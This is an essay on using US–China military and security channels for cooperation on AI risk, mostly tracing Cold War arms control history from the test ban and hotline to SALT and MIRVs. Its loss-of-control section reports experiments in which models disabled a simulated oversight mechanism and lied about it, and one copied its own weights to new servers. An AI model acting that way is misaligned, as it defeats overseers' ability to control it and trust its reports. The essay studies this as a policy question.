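# Military and security channels as a route to international cooperation on AI risk

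## What security channels are and why they might carry AI risk

A security channel is a line of communication between rival states, run by members of their security establishments (armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services, weapons laboratories and national security staff). Channels can last for decades or for a single negotiation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used them to reduce the risk that a mistake or a misread signal would start a nuclear war. Since 2023, several former officials and scholars have argued that the United States and China need something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them want the talks to cover the possibility that an AI system escapes human control.

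Diplomats classify talks with a rival by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, many of them former officials. A Track 2 group can pass an idea to a government but cannot commit anyone to it. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026), both of whom once worked in government, discuss it from the American side. Edelman argues that outsiders can try out an idea while governments keep full deniability, and that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. Hass reports hearing scepticism about such talks both during and after government service.

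Arms control limits what weapons a state may have, test, deploy or use. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, limited missile defences. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes misunderstanding less likely without changing either side's forces. *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* (Ashford, 2021) traces these measures to the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the next crisis from spiralling out of control, as Berlin and Cuba nearly had. They began with a small step, the hotline between the White House and the Kremlin.

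The US–China steps of 2026 belong with the hotline. In September the two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI, which finance officials lead, and to open a channel for AI incidents. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that this is not arms control. The steps would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they come with no verification or enforcement. Lonergan judges them instead as confidence-building measures, which reduce opacity and help rivals communicate so that an accident is less likely to escalate. That changes what counts as success. It would be unfair to mark the channel down for failing to slow anyone's research; the better test is whether officials use it when something goes wrong. (The American text speaks of a "Super Intelligence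 (SI) Dialogue". Super intelligence has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since September 2026, and it does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

### Three different dangers

People who call for talks on "AI risk" often don't say which risk they mean. They could mean at least three, which require different things from a channel.

One risk is misuse by third parties, such as terrorists or criminals. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) gives the example of an individual who uses AI models to engineer a dangerous pathogen or to launch autonomous cyberattacks on power grids or hospital networks. The harm to victims would be the same whether that person lived in China or the United States. Concern rose in both countries after the American company Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) called the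 model's cyberattack capabilities unprecedented. Officials have also been more willing to name misuse by third parties than other AI risks. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) likewise treats misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

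Military AI creates a separate danger of accidents and unintended escalation between the two states. The gravest cases involve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. An AI tool that misread sensor data could give a false alarm to a commander who has only minutes to decide. Human control is the principle that a person rather than a machine makes a given military decision, though states differ on what it requires. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this principle for the decision to use nuclear weapons.

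War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft. If the aircraft had been crewed, these manoeuvres would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the code of conduct that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in 1972. The same gap in the rules would apply to autonomous aircraft, though an uncrewed aircraft may have no AI on board and be flown by a human on the ground.

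Loss of control is a different kind of danger because it need not involve a human adversary. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing and permission to run code.

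The propensity could come from a person who instructs the system to evade control. The more common worry is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin. This kind of misalignment is common and mostly harmless. It becomes a step towards loss of control only in a system that can resist correction.

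The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws mainly on laboratory work for evidence of that ability. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do, because the researchers had arranged the opportunity and, in the first case, worded the instruction forcefully.

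The experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. They also found that models had become better at recognising tests, which makes such judgements harder to trust. By November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reported rising real-world pressure from frontier AI risks, based on safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments. That finding covers far more than loss of control.

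Diplomatic language does not clearly separate military accidents from loss of control. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan reads this as echoing the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and that may well be right, but the same words would also apply to a commercial model that nobody can shut down.

### The case for using these channels

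The best-known version of the argument is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. It starts from the observation that two adversaries racing to build nuclear weapons still found "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted the bomb to spread to other states or to terrorists, so each secured its own arsenal and told the other how. Once neither could attack the other without being destroyed itself, each also learned to limit its actions and looked for ways to persuade the other to do the same.

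Kissinger and Allison saw the United States and China as the only two AI superpowers and thought they had only a short time to agree on guidelines. They saw little merit in pausing or banning AI, or in creating a global body to control it. In their view, these ideas repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. The obvious precedent is the American plan of 1946 to hand all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Kissinger and Allison proposed starting more modestly, with a private conversation in which each president would explain how he assessed the risks and what his country was doing about them. An advisory group of scientists and other experts, on the Track 2 model, would follow. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) again recommended nuclear history as a guide.

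Soldiers and intelligence officers play little part in that plan, but former security officials have taken part in other talks. In April 2026, Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing with the China researcher Karson Elmgren to talk specifically about loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they describe this as the risk that people can no longer reliably supervise or correct advanced AI systems because the systems have become too capable and autonomous. They write that common cause on such a risk "is not a concession". Some in China share this view, including Xiao (2026), who in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* counts AI safety among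 the few remaining areas where meaningful cooperation is possible.

Put together from these advocates, the argument has four premises:

1. Rival security establishments have cooperated before.
2. They did so from a shared interest in avoiding accidents.
3. Loss of control of AI is a shared danger of the same kind.
4. Security officials have the access and standing to act on it.

If all four hold, security channels are a promising place to take up loss of control. Each can fail separately.

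The two superpowers did cooperate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists agreements on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, biological weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space, along with the naval rules of 1972 (CNAS, 2021). But the list shows only which states made agreements, and the premise is about institutions inside those states. The premise would be in doubt if the archives showed that presidents and diplomats made these deals over the objections of their generals.

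Cheating would be another problem. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* concedes this but argues that the convention still did good, because hardly any state now claims to have such weapons and scientists cannot admit to working on them. The Soviet violations are a worrying precedent for AI, since a secret AI project is more like a secret laboratory than a missile silo.

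Kissinger and Allison's history shows several motives for agreements. Fear of mistakes led to the informal understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's surveillance. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests protected citizens from fallout, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved a duopoly. Evidence that agreements came mainly when they saved money or locked in an advantage would weaken the premise.

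Countries can stop cooperating even when their shared fear persists. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, despite the two countries' common interest in avoiding nuclear war. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear buildup as key obstacles to extending it. According to the same paper, concern about AI has meanwhile brought modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms control formats. The common interest may therefore still be strong enough for less demanding steps.

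Some advocates of dialogue do not base their case on a shared interest. In July 2026 former senior US officials who had handled China affairs argued that a new AI dialogue would serve American security, even if it were dialogue for its own sake. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, explained why in remarks that Chow reports. She said that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", and that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, much less exploit them. This argument is probably easier to make to a sceptical Congress than an appeal to common cause, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little. Edelman, by contrast, sees no point in conversation for its own sake and bases the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on mutual interest, without claiming mutual trust.

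Much of the doubt about using security channels for AI risk concerns whether AI poses the same kind of danger as nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison themselves thought the differences at least as significant as the similarities. Private companies drive AI development, whereas governments drove the development of nuclear weapons. AI deployment is also harder to observe than missiles, which an adversary can count, and AI advances too fast for negotiations that take decades. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes a related objection from sceptics, that a general-purpose civilian technology will be exceptionally hard to control. These points weigh more heavily against treaties than against a hotline, which does not require either side to count the other's systems.

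A deeper problem is that the two sides may not both believe in the danger. Everyone in 1962 knew what a nuclear weapon would do, but experts still disagree over whether losing control of AI is plausible. Some take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time. The premise would fail in practice if leaders in either capital thought the risk was remote, or worth running to win. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

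The premise would also be much weaker if the rivalry itself made a joint response impossible. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* makes this argument against Kissinger and Allison. The United States practises technology denial, using export controls and similar measures to keep advanced technology from a rival, and has aimed such controls at China since October 2022. The article considers China unlikely to help build a non-proliferation system for AI while it is the target of another.

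**Access and standing.** The participants in nuclear talks came from the institutions that held the weapons. No security ministry holds frontier AI in that way; as Edelman puts it, "there is no state monopoly on AI". Officials might still bring something that companies lack. On the April trip, Kelly contributed a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, adapted from the warning practices of intelligence agencies. But Kelly, Beall and Elmgren went as researchers, with no government mandate, and finance officials have led on the government side. If security officials are missing from the talks that matter, or attend them but discuss only weapons, the fourth premise fails even if the other three hold.

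A proposal published in Lawfare calls for an AI hotline, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines, modelled on the 1963 hotline and a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. It would cover both military systems and civilian frontier models, and would leave export controls aside for now. A defence ministry reporting a military incident would be describing its own equipment, but it could warn a rival about a runaway civilian model only if the company that built the model had first told the government.

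## 1945 to 1963: the test ban and the first hotline

After the 1946 plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union went seventeen years without a bilateral agreement on nuclear dangers. In the summer of 1963 they agreed on a hotline and then, together with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline took about six months from proposal to signature, while the test ban took five years, starting with a meeting of scientists.

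### Two conferences in Geneva

Public fear of fallout grew after 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to trace the argument that followed inside the US government. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought a halt to testing would improve America's image. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear weapons programme, opposed a halt, as did senior Pentagon officials. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union put pressure on the US government by announcing that it had stopped testing. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then agreed to ask experts whether anyone could detect a secret test.

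The experts met from 1 July to 21 August. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account from inside the CIA, the Soviet delegates spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The Western team replied that the agenda was technical and did not cover the decision to stop testing. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way.

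The delegates then asked first what sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio pulses could each reveal about an explosion, then what instruments would pick them up, and finally how many stations the world would need. The two sides could address much of their disagreement by showing each other evidence. When the Soviets presented theoretical ranges for acoustic detection, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

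Political sensitivities took longer to overcome. For weeks the Soviets resisted using aircraft to collect debris, apparently because they feared espionage. They agreed once each country was to use its own planes over its territory, with foreign observers aboard. The West first wanted about 650 stations to identify one-kiloton explosions, while the Soviets wanted 100. Both sides then relaxed the standard to five kilotons, and the Soviets accepted the Western figure of 160 to 170 stations, including 15 to 20 on Soviet soil, each with at least 30 staff. They also accepted in principle that inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

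According to Scoville, the Soviets wanted an agreed report and would concede a sound technical point to get one. It probably helped that the report avoided the hardest questions. Burr and Montford point out that it was ambiguous about who would work at the stations and how the control organisation would decide that an inspection was necessary. The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the findings, especially because Soviet experts agreed with them, and offered to stop testing for a year.

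The conference on surprise attack met in Geneva that November and December and ended without even an agreed agenda. The Soviet side wanted to discuss troop cuts in Europe and a Germany without nuclear weapons, while the Western side would discuss only methods of observation. They had had much the same argument in July, but this time neither side gave way. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, quotes a historian's verdict of "futility and frustration".

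The Americans also had private doubts about their own proposals. In a *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the chemist George Kistiakowsky describes growing concern about the inspection system that American papers at Geneva had praised. Inspectors would learn the location, readiness and protection of US striking forces, and if the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great advantage. Inspectors cannot warn of a surprise attack without watching the forces themselves, whereas a seismic station reveals little about the bombers nearby.

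### Earthquakes and inspections

Test ban negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and a moratorium on testing began. Underground tests were the main technical obstacle because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists can therefore tell them apart if enough stations record the first movement clearly, but background noise can hide that movement when the tremor is small.

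The experts had expected 20 to 100 unidentified events a year at five kilotons or above. Within months the Americans wanted to revise the experts' conclusions, because data from new underground tests had persuaded the Air Force office tracking foreign nuclear programmes that earthquakes were more numerous and harder to identify than the experts had assumed. Dulles feared that the Soviets would see the reversal as a "breach of faith", and they did denounce it as a diversion. They were also right to challenge the figures, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford report that its work was so secret that several years passed before a re-evaluation revealed the error.

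Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, argued that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less, in theory by a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton test would then look like a half-kiloton tremor. In July 1959 Kistiakowsky, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that to have a real chance of catching small tests, inspectors would have to visit every Soviet tremor of that size, about 1,715 a year. Even a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, which was barely practical. But the theory survived scrutiny, and it gave opponents of a ban an objection that more monitoring stations could not fully overcome.

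Negotiators bargained instead over a quota of visits large enough to deter cheating. The two sides' figures moved closer but never met.

| Period | Annual inspections in the Soviet Union: US and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from late in the year |
| December 1962 to early 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |
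| July 1963 | Prepared to drop the comprehensive ban | None |

By early 1963, seismology could not explain the gap between five inspections and three. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had spoken of getting "qualified observers" into the country as a benefit in itself. Khrushchev also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in late 1962. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and an aide confirmed this, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

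The moratorium had already collapsed by then. Khrushchev, under pressure from the Soviet military, resumed testing on 1 September 1961 after announcing that he would. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would break a moratorium openly rather than risk being caught testing secretly.

### The Joint Chiefs' objections and their price

President Kennedy wanted a comprehensive ban largely to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the American armed services, objected in an April memorandum to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the Soviets could develop important weapons through underground tests too small to detect, while the United States would forgo the same work. They also wrote that America could achieve or maintain superiority in every area of nuclear technology only "through an energetic test program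 in all environments". This claim is hard to reconcile with their assurance that they did not oppose a fully effective ban in principle, since even a ban that nobody could evade would have ended the test programme they thought essential.

McNamara disagreed. In a memorandum from about July 1962, he had told Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead in smaller, efficient weapons and a ban would slow both sides. He later argued that the risk to the country was greater without a treaty than with one. But the Chiefs would testify before the Senate, and their opposition would have defeated a treaty.

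On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev called for a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, outer space and underwater. Each side could monitor such a ban from outside the other's territory, so the question of inspection became irrelevant. Secret correspondence and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June had already prepared the way for new talks. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, completed the text in Moscow between 15 and 25 July.

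The Chiefs disliked this version too. In the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they called such a treaty "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only overriding nonmilitary considerations could justify it. Four weeks later they supported it. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* still accepted that the United States would be unable to overtake the Soviet lead in very large weapons. What outweighed this was the hope of slowing proliferation and reducing tension, together with the prospect of dividing China from the Soviet Union. They also asked for four safeguards:

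- a comprehensive and "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
- modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep scientists;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September. Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy adviser, later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price". To meet the third safeguard, the AEC and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff available until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. The first safeguard probably mattered more, because underground tests became routine and both sides went on developing warheads.

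The treaty ended American, British and Soviet atmospheric testing, which was a gain for public health. But it offers only limited support for the idea that military leaders accept restraint because they share a rival's fear of accidents. The Chiefs accepted a treaty that let weapons work continue and might split their enemies, and their most serious remaining worry was that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant.

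### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev relied on ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages arrived many hours late. At one point Khrushchev's letters contradicted each other, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow intended. Miller traces the idea of a direct link to at least 1958, but the crisis made it urgent. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed a link in a paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The paper warned that in a crisis an accident or unauthorised act might look deliberate and provoke a hasty response. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two sides signed on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

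The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. According to FAS, the Americans wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

The hotline carried typed text. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. The two sides encrypted messages with one-time tape, a random key that operators never reuse, and each delivered key tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. A press caption reproduced by the Crypto Museum describes a Soviet teleprinter arriving at the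 Pentagon that August and a plan to exchange messages in both Russian and English to guard against translation errors.

In the first tests of the hotline, Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, and the Soviets replied with a poetic description of a Moscow sunset. The cable was less secure than the cipher, and according to Electrospaces (2012), a Danish bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

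Military personnel ran the American end of the hotline, although it was meant for political leaders. The terminal was in the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, where teams worked eight-hour shifts. On each team, a non-commissioned officer looked after the equipment and a commissioned officer translated.

The hotline was first used in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. Neither had used it in the tense weeks before the war, but during the war they exchanged twenty messages. President Johnson used them to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel and arrange a ceasefire. But on 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about Israeli operations in Syria was wrong, and threatened action that might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson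 ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped, partly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights. Miller concludes that the hotline had intensified the crisis at one critical moment. Hotline messages also moved faster than ordinary diplomacy, so leaders overlooked a key meeting between diplomats.

### Who proposed, who drafted and who resisted

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, was the hotline's most persistent advocate. Mason Willrich, an official at the civilian Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. Moscow's acceptance surprised Washington. Miller describes no campaign by the military against the idea, perhaps because the hotline cost little and did not require anyone to give up weapons.

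In June 1958 Dulles asked Eisenhower's scientific advisers to explore the problem of surprise attack. In August the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared for what it called discussions, not negotiations. The armed forces had no draft agreement to dispute, and some of the strongest American doubts came from a scientist taking part.

The test ban divided the American security establishment. Eisenhower decided to explore a halt partly because a 1958 panel judged that monitoring a ban was technically feasible. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the panel's members, who all came from the Air Force, the Defense Department, the CIA, the AEC or a weapons laboratory, except for the chairman, the Cornell physicist Hans Bethe. The laboratories were also divided. Edward Teller of Livermore argued that a country could cheat by muffling underground tests,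 and Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed. Khrushchev personally refused further inspections, but the documents used here are mostly American and reveal little about what Soviet generals and weapons scientists wanted.

In August 1962 American and British officials drafted the text that became the treaty, but its basic design was older. In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, had proposed banning atmospheric tests while leaving underground ones legal until the parties resolved verification. Dulles thought this politically impossible. Eisenhower made a similar offer that April, and the Soviets turned it down. The final treaty was close to what McCone had wanted, but the AEC lost a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions in the banned environments, which Harriman gave up in return for Soviet agreement to a right of withdrawal.

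## 1964 to 1979: strategic arms talks and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1963 test ban did not limit how many missiles either side could build. By late 1966 the CIA thought the Soviet Union was adding launchers faster than Washington had anticipated. The Soviets were also building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. President Johnson proposed arms talks that December. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to trace what followed. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin agreed in principle, but when he met Johnson in June 1967 he changed the subject whenever missiles came up, because the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had not authorised him to bargain. The two governments later planned to start talks in September 1968, but Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia the day before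 the planned announcement.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under President Nixon, and led to two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with about 1,600 land-based missiles on the Soviet side and 1,054 on the American. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as essentially a "holding action" until the two sides could negotiate something more comprehensive. At the same summit, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which they had negotiated in two sessions of nine days, compared with two and a half years for SALT.

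### Kissinger's private channel

Nixon had little interest in arms control. A few weeks before the Moscow summit he told Kissinger, then his national security adviser, that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. He wanted Soviet help in getting out of Vietnam, and he distrusted both his secretary of state and the head of his SALT delegation. In February 1969 Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, set up a private backchannel that bypassed both officials. It was an unusual security channel, since a member of the national security staff ran the American end but no soldier took part.

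Gerard Smith, who also directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the official delegation. The other delegates included Paul Nitze for the Pentagon and General Royal Allison for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Raymond Garthoff, the delegation's executive secretary, described its work in an interview for ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy. Smith tried to keep the delegation united, and even showed the other delegates messages that Kissinger had meant for him alone. The Soviet chairman, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov, disliked exploratory conversation, so he appointed two subordinates to have it with Garthoff. Some Pentagon and Joint Chiefs staff resented this because it left the informal bargaining to State Department and arms control officials.

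But Kissinger and Dobrynin were settling larger questions without any of them. On 21 January 1971 Smith suggested to Nixon that the United States might seek a complete ban on ABM systems. Two days later Kissinger offered Dobrynin a different deal, in which Moscow would keep its defences and the United States would build three sites to protect its missiles. In April Dobrynin agreed that the two sides could discuss offensive limits before finishing an ABM agreement, and on 20 May Nixon announced a breakthrough. When Semenov sounded out Smith about a complete ABM ban that July, Nixon refused to let Smith pursue it, on the grounds that it would endanger the May understanding.

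Kieninger thinks the private channel kept both countries from reaching a better agreement. Dobrynin saw more value in it. At a 1994 conference of former officials, transcribed in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch 1994), he said that such channels let each side explain a position in advance and work without publicity. President Carter gave up the practice, and in March 1977 Moscow flatly rejected his proposal for deep cuts. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, doubted that a backchannel would have helped, because the disagreements were real and both sides had stated them openly. Dobrynin conceded that Moscow had known for months that Carter wanted deep cuts, which somewhat weakens his case for the channel.

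The Joint Chiefs supported the 1972 agreements on terms much like those of 1963, asking Congress for assurances of good intelligence on Soviet forces, an active modernisation programme and vigorous weapons research. At the same time, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, pressed for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. After the first SALT agreement and the Vietnam ceasefire, the administration raised the defence budget by about 5 per cent, according to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*.

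Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence budgets, urged Nixon in June 1972 to replace the SALT delegation. In January 1973 Nixon removed General Allison and most of the State Department and arms control officials who had worked on the talks. Nitze protested and kept his place. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, records that Nixon let Jackson choose the Chiefs' next representative, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. Garthoff believed that Allison was removed for maintaining a common front with the civilians. His removal probably discouraged other officers from doing the same.

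### Soviet diplomats and Soviet weapons

On paper, the Soviet Union made arms control policy collectively. In 1969 the Politburo set up a commission, known as the Big Five, to supervise the negotiations, with an interagency working group called "the Five" beneath it. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who took part in this system, describe it in *The Big Five*; Detinov was a general. The commission gave the foreign ministry a formal role, but the ministry's diplomats still did not know what weapons their country had.

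Dobrynin was frank about this in a session of the 1994 conference that the National Security Archive has published. The military developed the negotiating positions, he said, and diplomats "did not even know the names of our own weapons". They used American names instead, and Dobrynin wrote the English word "Backfire" in his telegrams to Moscow about a disputed Soviet bomber. He once asked Gromyko why negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield to see the aircraft they were discussing, but secrecy made this impossible. He also claimed that Soviet negotiators never volunteered a figure for their own nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted or adjusted it.

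Some Soviet officers wanted to preserve this ignorance. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Graham Allison, 1974) recounts a formal session at which Semenov became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, broke with protocol to correct him. Ogarkov then asked a senior American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

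The anecdote comes from the American side, but Dobrynin's recollections make it credible. He was careful to call the problem a gap in communication, not a disagreement, and said that diplomats, officers and KGB staff worked well together during the negotiations. Still, a general who controls the data can decide how much is open to negotiation. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, likewise finds that the Russian military's influence over arms control depends partly on whether it can monopolise information. It adds that Moscow is probably serious when the General Staff's nuclear planners take part. The Americans therefore needed Soviet officers at the talks, even though those officers had reasons to keep the discussion narrow.

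### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. Johnson authorised the American programme in 1965, partly because many warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. MIRVs were also cheap, because the United States could double or triple its warheads without building another silo.

They also made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys at most 500 silos and has no missiles left. With eight warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 250 missiles and still have 750. In a crisis, each side would then have reason to fear waiting. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that the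 Soviets could fit eight warheads to each SS-9 by 1978, so that 400 missiles could deliver 3,200 warheads against the Minuteman force.

Any ban on MIRVs had to come early, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. In 1968 Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to ban MIRVs, but they left the idea out of their preparations for SALT because the Chiefs would have resisted it. Smith tried again in the spring of 1969 with a proposal called "Stop-Where-We-Are", which would have frozen launchers and prohibited MIRVs and ABM systems. By June the United States had conducted seven flight tests of MIRVed missiles and scheduled another 21 for the following year.

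The Chiefs objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". They wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, as they had since 1967. Smith's agency, the State Department and Kissinger's scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Even Laird acknowledged in June 1969 that a ban would be in the American interest, though he had changed his mind by September.

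In April 1970, after pressure from Congress, the United States proposed a MIRV ban. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspection. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Each proposal favored the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and could have kept manufacturing under their own proposal, while the Soviets needed tests to catch up. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and be unacceptable to Moscow. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that the approach "almost insures a new round of arms competition".

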